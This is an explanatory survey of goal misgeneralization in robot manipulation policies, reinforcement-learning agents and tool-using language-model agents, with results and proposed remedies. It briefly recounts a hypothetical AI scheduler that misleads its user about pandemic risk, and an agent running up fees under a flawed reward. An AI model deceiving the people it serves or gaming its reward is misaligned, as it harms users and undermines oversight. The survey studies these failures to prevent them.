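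On the physical arm, success rose by 17.2 percentage points on average. The arm still had difficulty with the three cups, taking the middle one in 7 of 10 trials when told to take the left one. In a version of the experiment with no demonstrations of putting a cup on a plate, the arm succeeded at that task in 3 of 10 trials without guidance and 8 of 10 with it. Guidance only rescales what the policies already produce, so the arm must have had most of the skill beforehand.

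### When the object moves

A policy that goes to the wrong object may be ignoring the instruction, or it may be using the instruction to recall where the named object used to be. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by testing six vision-language-action models on LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tasks, and recording the first object the gripper closed on.

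In one test, the instruction stayed the same but the requested object swapped places with another. For example, the arm was asked for the alphabet soup when butter stood in the soup's usual spot. Five of the models closed the gripper at the old spot in 796 of 800 trials and never on the moved object. π0.5 went to the old spot in 121 of 200 trials and reached the moved object in 42.

This result fits both explanations, because the scene's usual task took place at the old spot and the requested object usually stood there too. In another test, the researchers therefore left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. They chose scenes where that object was not in its own usual spot, so that an arm could go to three different places.

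| Model | Trials | Spot of the scene's usual task | Usual spot of the requested object | The requested object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues call it a scene shortcut when a robot goes to the scene's usual spot, and an instruction shortcut when it goes to the requested object's usual spot. Each shortcut corresponds to a different proxy goal. OpenVLA-OFT behaves as though its goal were to do whatever people do in the scene, and π0 as though its goal were to go where the requested object is normally kept. In the original LIBERO scenes, pursuing either proxy goal produces the same movements as following the instruction.

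π0.5 is not entirely tied to the usual spot. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects by less than 20 cm, it reached all of them. At 20 to 30 cm it reached 55%, and beyond 30 cm only 24%. They suggest that the policy recalls a familiar movement and then corrects it using what the cameras show near the gripper.

### Cutting one connection at a time

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether π0.5 failed to find the moved object or found it and went elsewhere. They first looked at the network's attention, which determines how strongly one part of the input influences the processing of another. In π0.5, attention from the words naming the object to the object's new position was 6.4 times the average for the image. In π0 and the other models measured, it was barely above average.

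Attention alone doesn't show that the policy uses the information, so Zhang and colleagues disabled parts of the network. In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement either directly or by changing how the network processes the image. The researchers blocked each route in turn and ran 200 trials with moved objects.

- With both routes working, the arm reached the moved object 29 times. (This is a stricter count than the earlier 42, because it leaves out two of the five tasks, where the object had moved to a spot that was familiar from other tasks.)
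- With the image route blocked, it never reached the object.
- With the direct route blocked, it reached the object 64 times, and successes across all five tasks rose from 15 to 81.

So π0.5 could find moved objects at least some of the time, but the direct route tended to send the arm back to the old spot. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. Both routes led to the same place during training, so training did not favor either one. Within robotics, this experiment comes closest to showing a policy that has learned both the intended goal and a proxy goal, much like the maze-solving network that headed partly for the cheese and partly for the corner.

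Their remedy, pathway-separated guidance, treats the two routes differently. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. If v is the refinement at one step, the method replaces it with

v + a·v_g − b·v_d

Here v_g is the part of the refinement that disappears when the image route is blocked, and v_d is the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1. The method doesn't require retraining the robot or giving it the object's location.

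On the ten LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved household objects, π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6% of trials, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Some of those trials overlapped with the ones used to choose a and b. On trials with no overlap, it reached the right object 42.5% of the time, up from 18.2%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

Guidance helped almost entirely by getting π0.5 to choose the right target. Once it had reached the right object, it completed the task 75% of the time without guidance and 78% with it. With guidance, it reached the moved milk carton in 46 of 50 trials, up from 0, which showed that the policy could fetch the carton even though it had looked wholly incapable of doing so.

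Zhang and colleagues also tried Fang and colleagues' method on the same tasks. It strengthens the whole effect of the instruction, including the memory of where the object used to be. In the alphabet soup task, it reduced reaching from 21 of 50 trials to 5. A method that corrects one proxy goal can therefore strengthen another, so engineers need to know which proxy goal a policy has learned before they choose a method.

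### The right object and a failed grasp

Other experiments found the opposite problem, in which the robot identifies the correct object but often fails to finish the task. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested policies on 50 simulated tasks and recorded separately whether the gripper came close to the correct object, whether it grasped that object and whether the arm finished the task. When the arm had to put a familiar object onto an unfamiliar one, a fine-tuned π0 approached the correct object in every trial, grasped it in 66.1% and finished the task in 24.4%.

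These results seem to conflict with LIBERO-CF, possibly because the tests differed in what else was on the table. Most of the basic scenes in *From Intention to Execution* held only the objects that the task needed, so the arm had little else to reach for. When the researchers added misleading objects and an instruction that required common sense, such as a request for orange juice with an orange nearby, π0 approached the correct object in only 38.9% of trials. The measure is also lenient, since it counts passing near the object at any moment. The policies had learned from recordings of physical robots but ran in a simulator, so the reverse of the usual sim-to-real gap may have caused some of the fumbling.

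A single success rate can't separate these failures, as Zhang and colleagues' results for SmolVLA show. SmolVLA's success rate was 0% in two groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects. It never reached the right object in one group, but in the other it reached the right object 88.8% of the time and still never finished the task.

Many robustness tests nevertheless report only success rates. *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut* (Lin, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a training method on 10,030 variations of LIBERO tasks that change the cameras, sensor noise, lighting, backgrounds, layouts, wording and the robot's starting position. The task stays the same throughout, and the score is the share of successes. The method raised that score by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

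### A test that separates the two failures

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, write the chance of success at each stage of a task as a product:

P(success) = P(reaches the right object) × P(success, given that it reached the right object)

For the left cup on the Franka arm, this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For the basket, it is 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, if an attempt at the right destination counts as reaching it. The product shows where a failure occurs, but a policy that never reaches the right object might be pursuing something else or failing to pursue anything competently. A fuller test combines measurements that these studies made separately.

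1. Start with a scene where the policy is reliable. Change the instruction, or move one object, so that the intended task and the familiar one require different movements.
2. Record the first object that the gripper closes on and where the arm puts it. An arm that picks up the right cup and carries it to the old destination has also gone wrong about the goal.
3. Record whether the arm completes some other task. Name the likely candidates beforehand, because almost any movement fits some goal in hindsight.
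4. Check separately whether the policy has the skill for the intended task.

| Reaches the intended object | Completes another task | Has the skill for the intended task | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Goal misgeneralization |
| No | Yes | No | Capability failure that looks purposeful |
| Yes | No | No | Capability failure |
| No | No | Unknown | Unclear without further tests |

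Checking for skill is the hardest part. Removing the old target, as in LIBERO-CF, takes little effort. Engineers can also move the gripper to the right object and let the policy take over. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* reports that this raised π0.5's rate of successful grasps from 64.5% to 95.8% in eight unfamiliar combinations of objects, destinations and scenes. The policy's skill mattered, because when the researchers replaced its actions after the handover with a simple routine that lowered and closed the gripper, success on the whole set of tasks fell from 94.5% to 38.1%.

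They built a full system, ReGuide, on this idea and tested it on a physical arm. With new objects or new pairings of objects and destinations, π0.5 alone succeeded in 15 of 100 trials, and with ReGuide it succeeded in 90. But a separate program located the objects, so these trials show that the arm could handle an object once it got there, not that the policy could have found it. Pathway-separated guidance provides stronger evidence on that point, since it uses only what the policy itself extracts from the images.

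Some systems that correct a robot's failures would be misleading as a test of its policy's skill. *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes target failures, where the policy goes for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as an empty grasp or a stalled movement. While the robot runs, the system first checks whether its record of the target still matches the scene. If it does and the arm makes no progress for a set time, the system diagnoses a failed pick or placement. It raised the success rate of a policy called OpenVLA from 0% to 93.4% on one set of moved objects. However, the system can hand the grasping and placing to a separate controller, so a success may not depend on the policy's skill at all.

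### How well the cases fit the definition

Shah and colleagues wanted their examples to meet two criteria beyond the conditions in their definition. The model should visibly keep its capabilities after the shift, and it should perform nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task in the new setting.

The three-cup experiment fits well. The arm followed the instruction for the middle cup but failed on most of the others, and it never dropped the wrong cup when picking it up. It also lifted the right-hand cup every time it tried, though in only three attempts. The evidence that it could do the left-cup task is thinner. In a separate set of trials, it succeeded 0 times out of 10 with no demonstrations of that task, once out of 10 after one demonstration, and 4 times out of 10 after two, and two demonstrations certainly count as quick tuning.

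OpenVLA-OFT most clearly pursued the wrong goal, but the evidence that it had the skill for the right one is also the weakest. On the ten LIBERO-CF tasks that named a different object to pick up, it completed the old task 97.6% of the time and never completed the new one. But it still did badly on the background-object tasks when the old target was gone. ReGuide raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on unfamiliar combinations from 14.0% to 70.8%, which suggests that it has much of the handling skill, though the same reservation applies about whether the policy itself finds the object. The most dramatic results in LIBERO-CF are therefore among the harder ones to classify under Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

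For the moved objects, whether a robot competently did the wrong task depends on the model and even on the object. π0.5 fits the definition for the milk, because guidance alone showed that it could find and fetch the carton. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, the network's attention hardly favoured the named object and guidance didn't help, which looks more like a failure to find the sauce. But a version of π0.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned reached the sauce in 98% of trials, and the definition leaves open whether such fine-tuning counts as "quick".

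Another objection is that returning to an old spot is a memorized movement, not a goal. This is somewhat persuasive for the five models that closed on whatever stood there, but less so for the middle cup, which the arm kept finding even though its position varied. Langosco and colleagues address this question in principle by comparing goal-directed agents with fixed-rule devices.

Neither Fang and colleagues' paper on LIBERO-CF nor the main text of *Seeing Is Not Reaching* uses the term "goal misgeneralization". Fang and colleagues write about "counterfactual failures" and "vision shortcuts", and Zhang and colleagues write about scene and instruction shortcuts. Classifying their results as goal misgeneralization is an interpretation. "Shortcut" is a broader term, because a shortcut can also make a robot fail without competently doing another task.

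Learning from demonstrations doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. The demonstrations matched their instructions, so the feedback was correct, and Shah and colleagues' definition covers any kind of learning. One of their examples involves no reward. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which it had to ask for the values before answering. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as what the number 6 was.

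But the evidence is limited. Most of it comes from variants of one simulated benchmark, whose scenes make shortcuts unusually easy to learn, and the physical trials included only ten attempts per instruction. Adding one or two demonstrations often helped in those trials, so changes to the training data may prevent many of these failures.

The policies in LIBERO-CF and LIBERO-PRO were trained and tested in the same simulator, and the physical arms, including the one that took the middle cup, learned from demonstrations on physical arms. So these tests also did not involve the move from simulation to reality that sim-to-real engineers work on.

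## Which tools help with both problems?

Several methods that protect a robot's skills in new situations can also correct a wrong goal, but correcting a goal takes more information. A policy can learn to tolerate a slippery floor without anyone asking what its goal is. Training can replace a proxy goal with the intended one only if it includes a situation where the two goals call for different behaviour and some signal about which behaviour is right. The regret-based choice of training scenes described above also depends on this information. Guidance that changes a robot model's output while it runs works best when engineers know which proxy the model has learned. The methods below get their information from demonstrators, rewards, people who answer questions, and language models.

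### Breaking misleading correlations in the training data

Suppose engineers train a network to drive by copying a human driver. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network may never brake. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out drives better, although it has less information.

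*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this example to explain how a policy can rely on something that accompanied the expert's action without causing it. The car that never brakes has a capability failure, because it doesn't competently do something else instead. But the left-shelf habit arises in the same way, from a cue that nearly always accompanied the correct movement.

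Their remedy starts from an observation x made up of n separate features. Any subset of the features might be what the expert was really responding to, so there are 2ⁿ candidates. They train one network to cover all of them:

π_G(x) = f([x ⊙ G, G])

Here G is a list of n ones and zeros, and multiplying the features by it hides those marked zero. Training draws G at random, so the network learns to act on any subset of the features. Two methods can then search for the right G. One runs the candidate policies and compares their total rewards. The other asks the expert what to do in the states where the candidates disagree most.

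They tested this on two simulated tasks, a car that has to climb a hill and a hopping robot, after adding the previous action to the observation as a misleading cue. Comparing rewards identified the right features within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked on both tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert keeps labelling the states the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of labels for the car and tens of thousands for the hopper to earn similar rewards. On three video games, comparing rewards still helped, but asking the expert did not.

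The search succeeds because the cue and the cause stop occurring together as soon as the learner acts for itself. But the cup stays on the left shelf whatever the arm does, so somebody still has to move it to the right shelf.

Later methods need less feedback but more prior knowledge or control. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that repeat their previous action. Because the researchers know in advance which cue is misleading, the learner never has to try anything out during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead vary the system's starting state and use the results to decide which features to hide. Their method needs no rewards or extra answers from the expert, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature the expert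 was responding to. They demonstrated it only on two simple control tasks.

### Perturbation training for robot models

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to a physical robot running π0.5. After ordinary fine-tuning, the policy often went for the wrong target, an object near its wrist camera. It also carried out the task poorly, usually lifting the gripper even when it had closed on nothing.

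They explain both with one quantity. Let d be a decision, such as which object to reach for, s a cue that is easy to pick up, and e the evidence that ought to settle the decision. The information that the evidence adds once the cue is known is

I(d; e | s)

In successful demonstrations, this can be close to zero because the cue and the evidence always agree, as when the requested object fills the wrist camera's view because the operator is reaching for it. It can also be close to zero because the decision never varies, as when operators always lift after closing the gripper. More demonstrations of the same kind leave it near zero.

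The researchers therefore made three changes to the training data:

- They inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path, so that the recorded movement was still correct.
- They rewrote instructions to specify the object, its position and how the robot grasped it.
- They added pieces of random motion and failed attempts, with labels that described what the robot had actually done.

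The table gives results for 50 pick-and-place tasks and for separate sets of 50 trials that tested the two failures.

| Training data | Success | Went for a distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Generic image noise and dropout | 44% | 60% | 82% |
| Inserted distractors only | 52% | 36% | 80% |
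| Relabelled motion only | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| All three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| No wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |

Each figure comes from only 50 trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large ones are informative. Inserted distractors mostly corrected the choice of target, and relabelled motion mostly corrected the empty lifts, but neither helped with the other problem. Generic noise, which is closest to ordinary domain randomization, barely helped with either.

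Removing the wrist camera produced the fewest grabs at distractors, but only because the policy had lost evidence it needed. It picked the instructed object in 48% of trials, against 90% for the fully trained policy. To detect this sort of false robustness, Liu and colleagues propose a score that pairs two kinds of edit to a policy's input. A "null" edit, such as a distractor off to one side, should leave the action unchanged. A "causal" edit, such as naming another object, should change it by a known amount. If R is how much the policy responds to null edits and S is the share of the required change it makes after causal ones, the score is

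2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failures in the targeted trials, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. Computing the score doesn't require running the robot.

All of this depends on knowing the right action. When the researchers placed distractors anywhere in the image, including in the gripper's path, success fell to 40% because the recorded movement was no longer correct. For each causal edit, they needed expert recordings from the same starting state under both conditions. Relabelling also can't supply a behaviour that nobody recorded, such as reopening the gripper after an empty grasp. An arm with the left-shelf habit would need recordings of people fetching a cup from the right-hand shelf.

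### Training against an adversary

In adversarial, or robust, reinforcement learning, the policy practises against the most damaging disturbance that an adversary can find within set limits. The objective is

max_π min_{δ∈Δ} J(π, δ)

where δ is a disturbance, such as a push on the gripper or an error in a motor command, and Δ is the set of disturbances the adversary may use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, list this kind of training among the established remedies for imprecise motors, and a related method among those for inaccurate simulated physics.

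Suppose the cup is always on the left shelf and the worst permitted push makes the arm drop it in 10% of runs. Training against such pushes reduces that to 2%, raising the worst-case score from 0.90 to 0.98. An arm that goes to the cup and an arm that goes to the left shelf improve equally, because they make the same movements under every push, so the objective gives them the same score. If the adversary is also allowed to move the cup to the right shelf, the worst-case score falls to zero for the arm that goes to the left shelf and stays at 0.98 for the arm that goes to the cup.

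The maze experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* support this reasoning, since the adversary there could choose layouts that separated the intended goal from the proxy goal. Letting an adversary push a robot harder does not replace that control over layouts, or a reward that is correct wherever the adversary uses it.

### Features that stay predictive across environments

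De Haan and colleagues argue that a change of situation alters how misleading cues relate to the expert's action but not how the true causes relate to it. A policy that relies only on the causes should therefore keep working. One way to look for such features is to compare several training environments and keep a feature φ only if the right action a depends on it in the same way in every pair of environments e and e′:

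p(a | φ(x), e) = p(a | φ(x), e′)

Suppose the cup is on the left shelf in 95% of scenes in one simulated kitchen and 70% in another. Always reaching left succeeds at different rates in the two kitchens, so the shelf fails the test. Reaching for the cup wherever it stands is right every time in both, so the cup's position passes. But if the cup were on the left in 95% of scenes in both kitchens, the shelf would pass too. The number of environments matters less than whether the proxy's reliability differs between them. Engineers also have to keep each environment's data separate, because pooling it would hide the difference.

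A driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from earlier work shows how much an unstable feature can hurt performance. Researchers trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game and gave one of them the car's recent path as an extra input. That network predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when it drove, it covered only about half the distance the other network did and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. A car's past movements predict a human driver's next action well, but that relationship changes once the network produces those movements itself.

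Finding stable features is hard when the input is an image, because one number inside the network may mix a useful feature with a misleading one. Even in the hill-climbing task, the method that asked the expert scored −165 instead of −140 after the researchers deliberately mixed the three input numbers. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that methods designed for generalizing across environments hardly beat ordinary training on image data.

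A similar-sounding method, popular in robotics, trains a network to produce matching features for simulated and real images. It helps an arm recognize a real cup after seeing only simulated ones. It would not correct the left-shelf habit, because the features for "left shelf" can match just as well as those for "cup".

### Keeping several hypotheses about the reward

If an agent has always found the coin at the end of the level, its experience fits at least two rewards, one for touching the coin and one for reaching the end. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm called ACE to make both hypotheses explicit.

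The agent first trained in CoinRun with the coin at the far right, which provided examples of images with and without a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward information, and saved the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. In one version, the agent trained to maximize the average of the two. In another, a person could look at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the correct candidate, which supplies one bit of information. The agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 steps in the new levels.

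| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Scripted policy that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Agent maximizing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| Agent maximizing the reward a person picked | 71.7% |

The scripted policy is a useful comparison because it gets many coins just by running into them. Armstrong and colleagues tested on 50,000 levels, so the differences are not due to chance. They also describe the agent turning back for a coin that the ordinary agent ignored. Still, an agent with the right reward missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the paper's description of the problem as solved seems premature. That agent may have needed more practice at reaching coins in awkward places, which is a capability problem.

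The method needs examples from the new environment, though they don't need labels. If the agent had explored only levels with the coin at the end, the data would not have favored either hypothesis, and the person would have had no informative images to choose between. The intended reward must also be among the candidates. For a robot arm in a real kitchen, the candidates might include "reach the left shelf" and "fetch a pale object" but not "fetch the cup".

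### Asking for help

An agent could also stop and ask for help whenever it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an agent trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end. On levels with the coin elsewhere, it could hand over a step to an expert agent trained on those levels.

They first made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. Any amount of help raised its score, but it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. This makes sense if the agent's confidence about its next action reflects the goal it has learned, because an agent heading for the far wall has no reason to hesitate beside a coin.

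Requesting help at random moments worked better than requesting it when the agent was unsure. A program that flagged unusual patterns in the agent's internal state did about as well as random requests, but its requests were unrelated to whether the coin was visible. To find out what was missing, the researchers trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to request help. The one that received the screen image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal state requested help less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of the time) than when it was not (13.4%), and mostly near ledges.

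Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably did not represent the coin at all. If so, no trigger based on that state could have detected that the coin had moved. The maze-solving network described earlier did represent the cheese despite having a wrong goal, so not every such agent has this problem. But engineers can't assume that an agent's internal state contains the information a trigger needs.

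A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments, including simulated robot manipulation. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again hard to beat. When the researchers trained the asking program on the test tasks, it did better in 15 of the 19 environments with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal state. Many of the test tasks were harder or larger versions of the training tasks, so these results are stronger evidence about missing skills than about wrong goals.

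### Robots that ask what their instructions mean

Robots that take written instructions can ask clarifying questions in words. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) criticizes most vision-language-action models for acting on instructions without asking questions, and describes one that detects when an instruction is ambiguous and asks about it before acting. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a service robot that keeps asking easy-to-answer questions about an object's attributes until only one object fits.

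This helps when the person's instruction is ambiguous about the goal. It would not have helped the arm that took the middle cup when someone asked for the left one, because that instruction was already clear. A robot also has to compare what it is about to do with what the person asked for.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that makes this comparison. In one task, a physical robot arm picks up a cup and puts it in a bin marked "clean" or "dirty".

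1. The policy proposes ten possible movements.
2. A learned model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words.
3. The vision-language model estimates how probable it is that each outcome is the one the person wants. It also considers the option "none of the above".
4. The system keeps every option y whose probability P(y) satisfies 1 − P(y) ≤ q.
5. If one movement remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and later learns from the correction.

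The researchers set the threshold q using 80 examples in which people had marked the correct options. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, guarantees that the kept options include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time. In the cup task, people intervened in about 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed.

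The system could catch an arm that is about to do the wrong task competently. If all ten proposed movements put the cup in the "clean" bin and the person asked for "dirty", the correct answer is "none of the above". But the robot would treat this as a missing skill, just as if it had proposed ten clumsy movements. A human correction could help with either problem, so this may not matter much in practice, but the number of requests for help doesn't show how often the robot had the wrong goal.

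A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applies only if new situations come from the same distribution as the 80 examples and the descriptions of outcomes are accurate. After a distribution shift, which is when a wrong goal is most likely to appear, the 85% figure may no longer hold.

Other robots ask for help when they stop making progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigating robot trained to request help based on its progress and on how useful past interventions were. This trigger suits a robot that is stuck, but it would catch a robot driving smoothly to the wrong room only if someone measured progress towards the right room.

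### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the human adviser with GPT-4 Turbo. They used the maze game in which a mouse learns to go to the upper right corner because the cheese is always in or near it.

They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 a description of the game, the goal and 300 sample runs. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the agent might be learning the cheese's location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and asked GPT-4 which of two runs it preferred, for about 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model R̂ on the answers, using the rule

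P(run 1 preferred) = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂))

where R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two runs. Finally, they resumed training in the *original* mazes with R̂ as the reward.

They repeated this while varying the size of the region where the cheese could appear during training. For seven sizes, the agent was better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze than an agent trained with the game's own reward throughout. The improvement was largest for a region of size 4, and there was no improvement for a region of size 1.

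The reward model had learned to penalize the agent for running to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. This failed at size 1 because the cheese was almost always in the corner in those training mazes, so the penalty almost never applied.

GPT-4 could judge runs through the mazes without being good at solving them. It was right 77% of the time about whether a run reached the cheese, on a set where half of the runs did, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. A newer model would presumably do both better, but it would still need to be told that the designers wanted cheese, as GPT-4 was in every request for a preference. For a robot arm, the language model would need to be told that the cup matters and the shelf does not, and to be shown runs with the cup on the right.

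### The sim-to-real framework for language-model agents

Language models that call software tools also train in tidier conditions than they meet in use. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues propose treating this as the same problem that roboticists have. They measure the gap much as Aljalbout and colleagues measure the performance gap, by comparing a policy's results in simulation and in real use, and they trace it to four sources:

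- Observation: a robot's camera is noisy, while a language-model agent may receive typing errors or a request in another language.
- Action: a robot's motors respond late or imprecisely, while an agent may have to choose between several tools with similar names.
- Transition: the simulated friction is wrong, or a call to a tool times out when it always worked in training.
- Reward: the training reward leaves out part of what matters in use, such as delays and fees.

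The main example from Liu, Chen and colleagues concerns observations. When users switched from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in its settings in Chinese when the software expected English. The researchers recommend robotics remedies such as domain randomization, but with typing errors and failed tool calls as the random variations instead of changes in friction. The paper is a research agenda and does not test these remedies.

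The "reward gap" resembles specification gaming more than goal misgeneralization, though readers could easily confuse it with the latter. Suppose an agent answers questions using either a free database or one that charges a fee. If training rewards only correct answers, the agent may run up a large bill once deployed. The reward was wrong because it left out the fee, and including the fee would fix it.

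Now suppose training subtracts the fee correctly but always lists the free database first. The agent could learn to use whichever database is first. If someone then reverses the list, the agent will competently query the expensive one. The reward was already correct, so the agent instead needs training examples with the list in a different order. A reward gap means that R_sim differs from R_real. In goal misgeneralization, the two can be identical while the policy pursues another reward R′ that agreed with them in training.

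*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four categories to test 21 models, but it uses "reward" in yet another sense. Its reward tests change the text that describes the tools, for instance by giving the right tool a misleading description and adding "_Fast" to the name of a wrong one. The scoring rule stays the same. Accuracy fell by roughly 40% in these tests and roughly 30% in tests with failed tool calls, but by less than 5% in tests with noisy wording.

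Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model on examples with altered wording, tools and descriptions. This closed about 27% of the gap on misleading descriptions. It closed about the same share of the gap on failed tool calls, which the training had not included, perhaps because the model had learned to keep trying. Some of the improvement on misleading descriptions might come from corrected goals. A model that chose "_Fast" tools may have learned a preference for speed, or the altered descriptions may have confused it. The benchmark measures whether the model called the right tool, so its scores can't separate those explanations.

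### What each tool needs

| Tool | Shift it addresses | Information it needs about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the causes of an expert's actions | A cue stops accompanying the right action | Rewards or expert answers in situations where the cue and the cause disagree |
| Perturbation training | New distractors, new wording, failed grasps | Which changes leave the right action the same, and recordings of the right action where it differs |
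| Adversarial disturbances | Pushes, motor errors, inaccurate physics | An adversary that can alter goal-relevant features, and a correct reward when it does |
| Stable features | Cues become more or less reliable | Separate environments in which the proxy is reliable to different degrees |
| Several reward hypotheses | The candidate goals come apart in a new environment | Unlabelled examples from that environment, and ideally a person's choice between the candidates |
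| Asking for help | Unfamiliar scenes, unclear instructions, missing skills | A helper who knows the goal, and a trigger that responds when goal-relevant features change |
| Language-model feedback | The goal moves away from its usual place | A statement of the goal, and distinguishing situations both for judging and for further training |
| Domain randomization for language-model agents | Typing errors, confusing tools, failed calls | A reward that includes real costs, and examples that separate the right tool from its usual cues |

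## Is goal misgeneralization just another robustness problem?

Goal misgeneralization is a robustness problem by definition, because robustness means still doing well after a distribution shift, and a policy that pursues a wrong goal fails to do that. The disagreement is over whether a method that makes policies more robust in general will also correct their goals. It may if it varies the right things, but it can also make a policy better at pursuing a wrong goal.

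### The case for treating them as one problem

Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a "strict subset" of generalization failures. Under their definitions, the goals consistent with a system's behaviour are the capabilities it shows without tuning. An arm that brought back the cup in every possible room would therefore be pursuing the intended goal, and could not be said to have learned the wrong one.

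The remedies overlap too. Shah and colleagues list more diverse training data first, and in discussing it they mention domain randomization, citing the robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training did correct the agent's goal. The DeepMind team whose agent followed a misleading partner similarly proposed training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to follow.

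In the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one repair helps with both failures. The agents plan by proposing intermediate targets, and an estimator predicts whether the agent can reach each one. Making the estimator more accurate gives the agent a better picture of what it can do and also helps it reject bad targets. But these targets are only steps toward a final goal, and if that goal were to reach the left shelf, a better estimator would help the arm get there.

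The argument from definition depends heavily on the word "every". The puck experiment randomized 95 quantities, and a policy that tolerates changes in all of them may still depend on a 96th that stayed the same during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the scheduler keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic, and even misleads her about the risk when she asks for a video call. Nobody training the scheduler in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic among the variations.

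Like regret-based training, the argument depends on a score that stays correct after the shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a system that answers questions about the weather. If the wind gauge jams and shows no wind, a system that acts optimally under every shift estimates the wind from its other data instead of repeating the reading, provided people check its answers against a different station. If they checked against the jammed gauge, the best-scoring answer would still be "no wind".

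### What robustness to many shifts implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and so can predict the effects of interventions. If the agent's regret stays below a small δ under every shift in the set, an observer could reconstruct such a model from the agent's policy alone, with errors that grow in proportion to δ.

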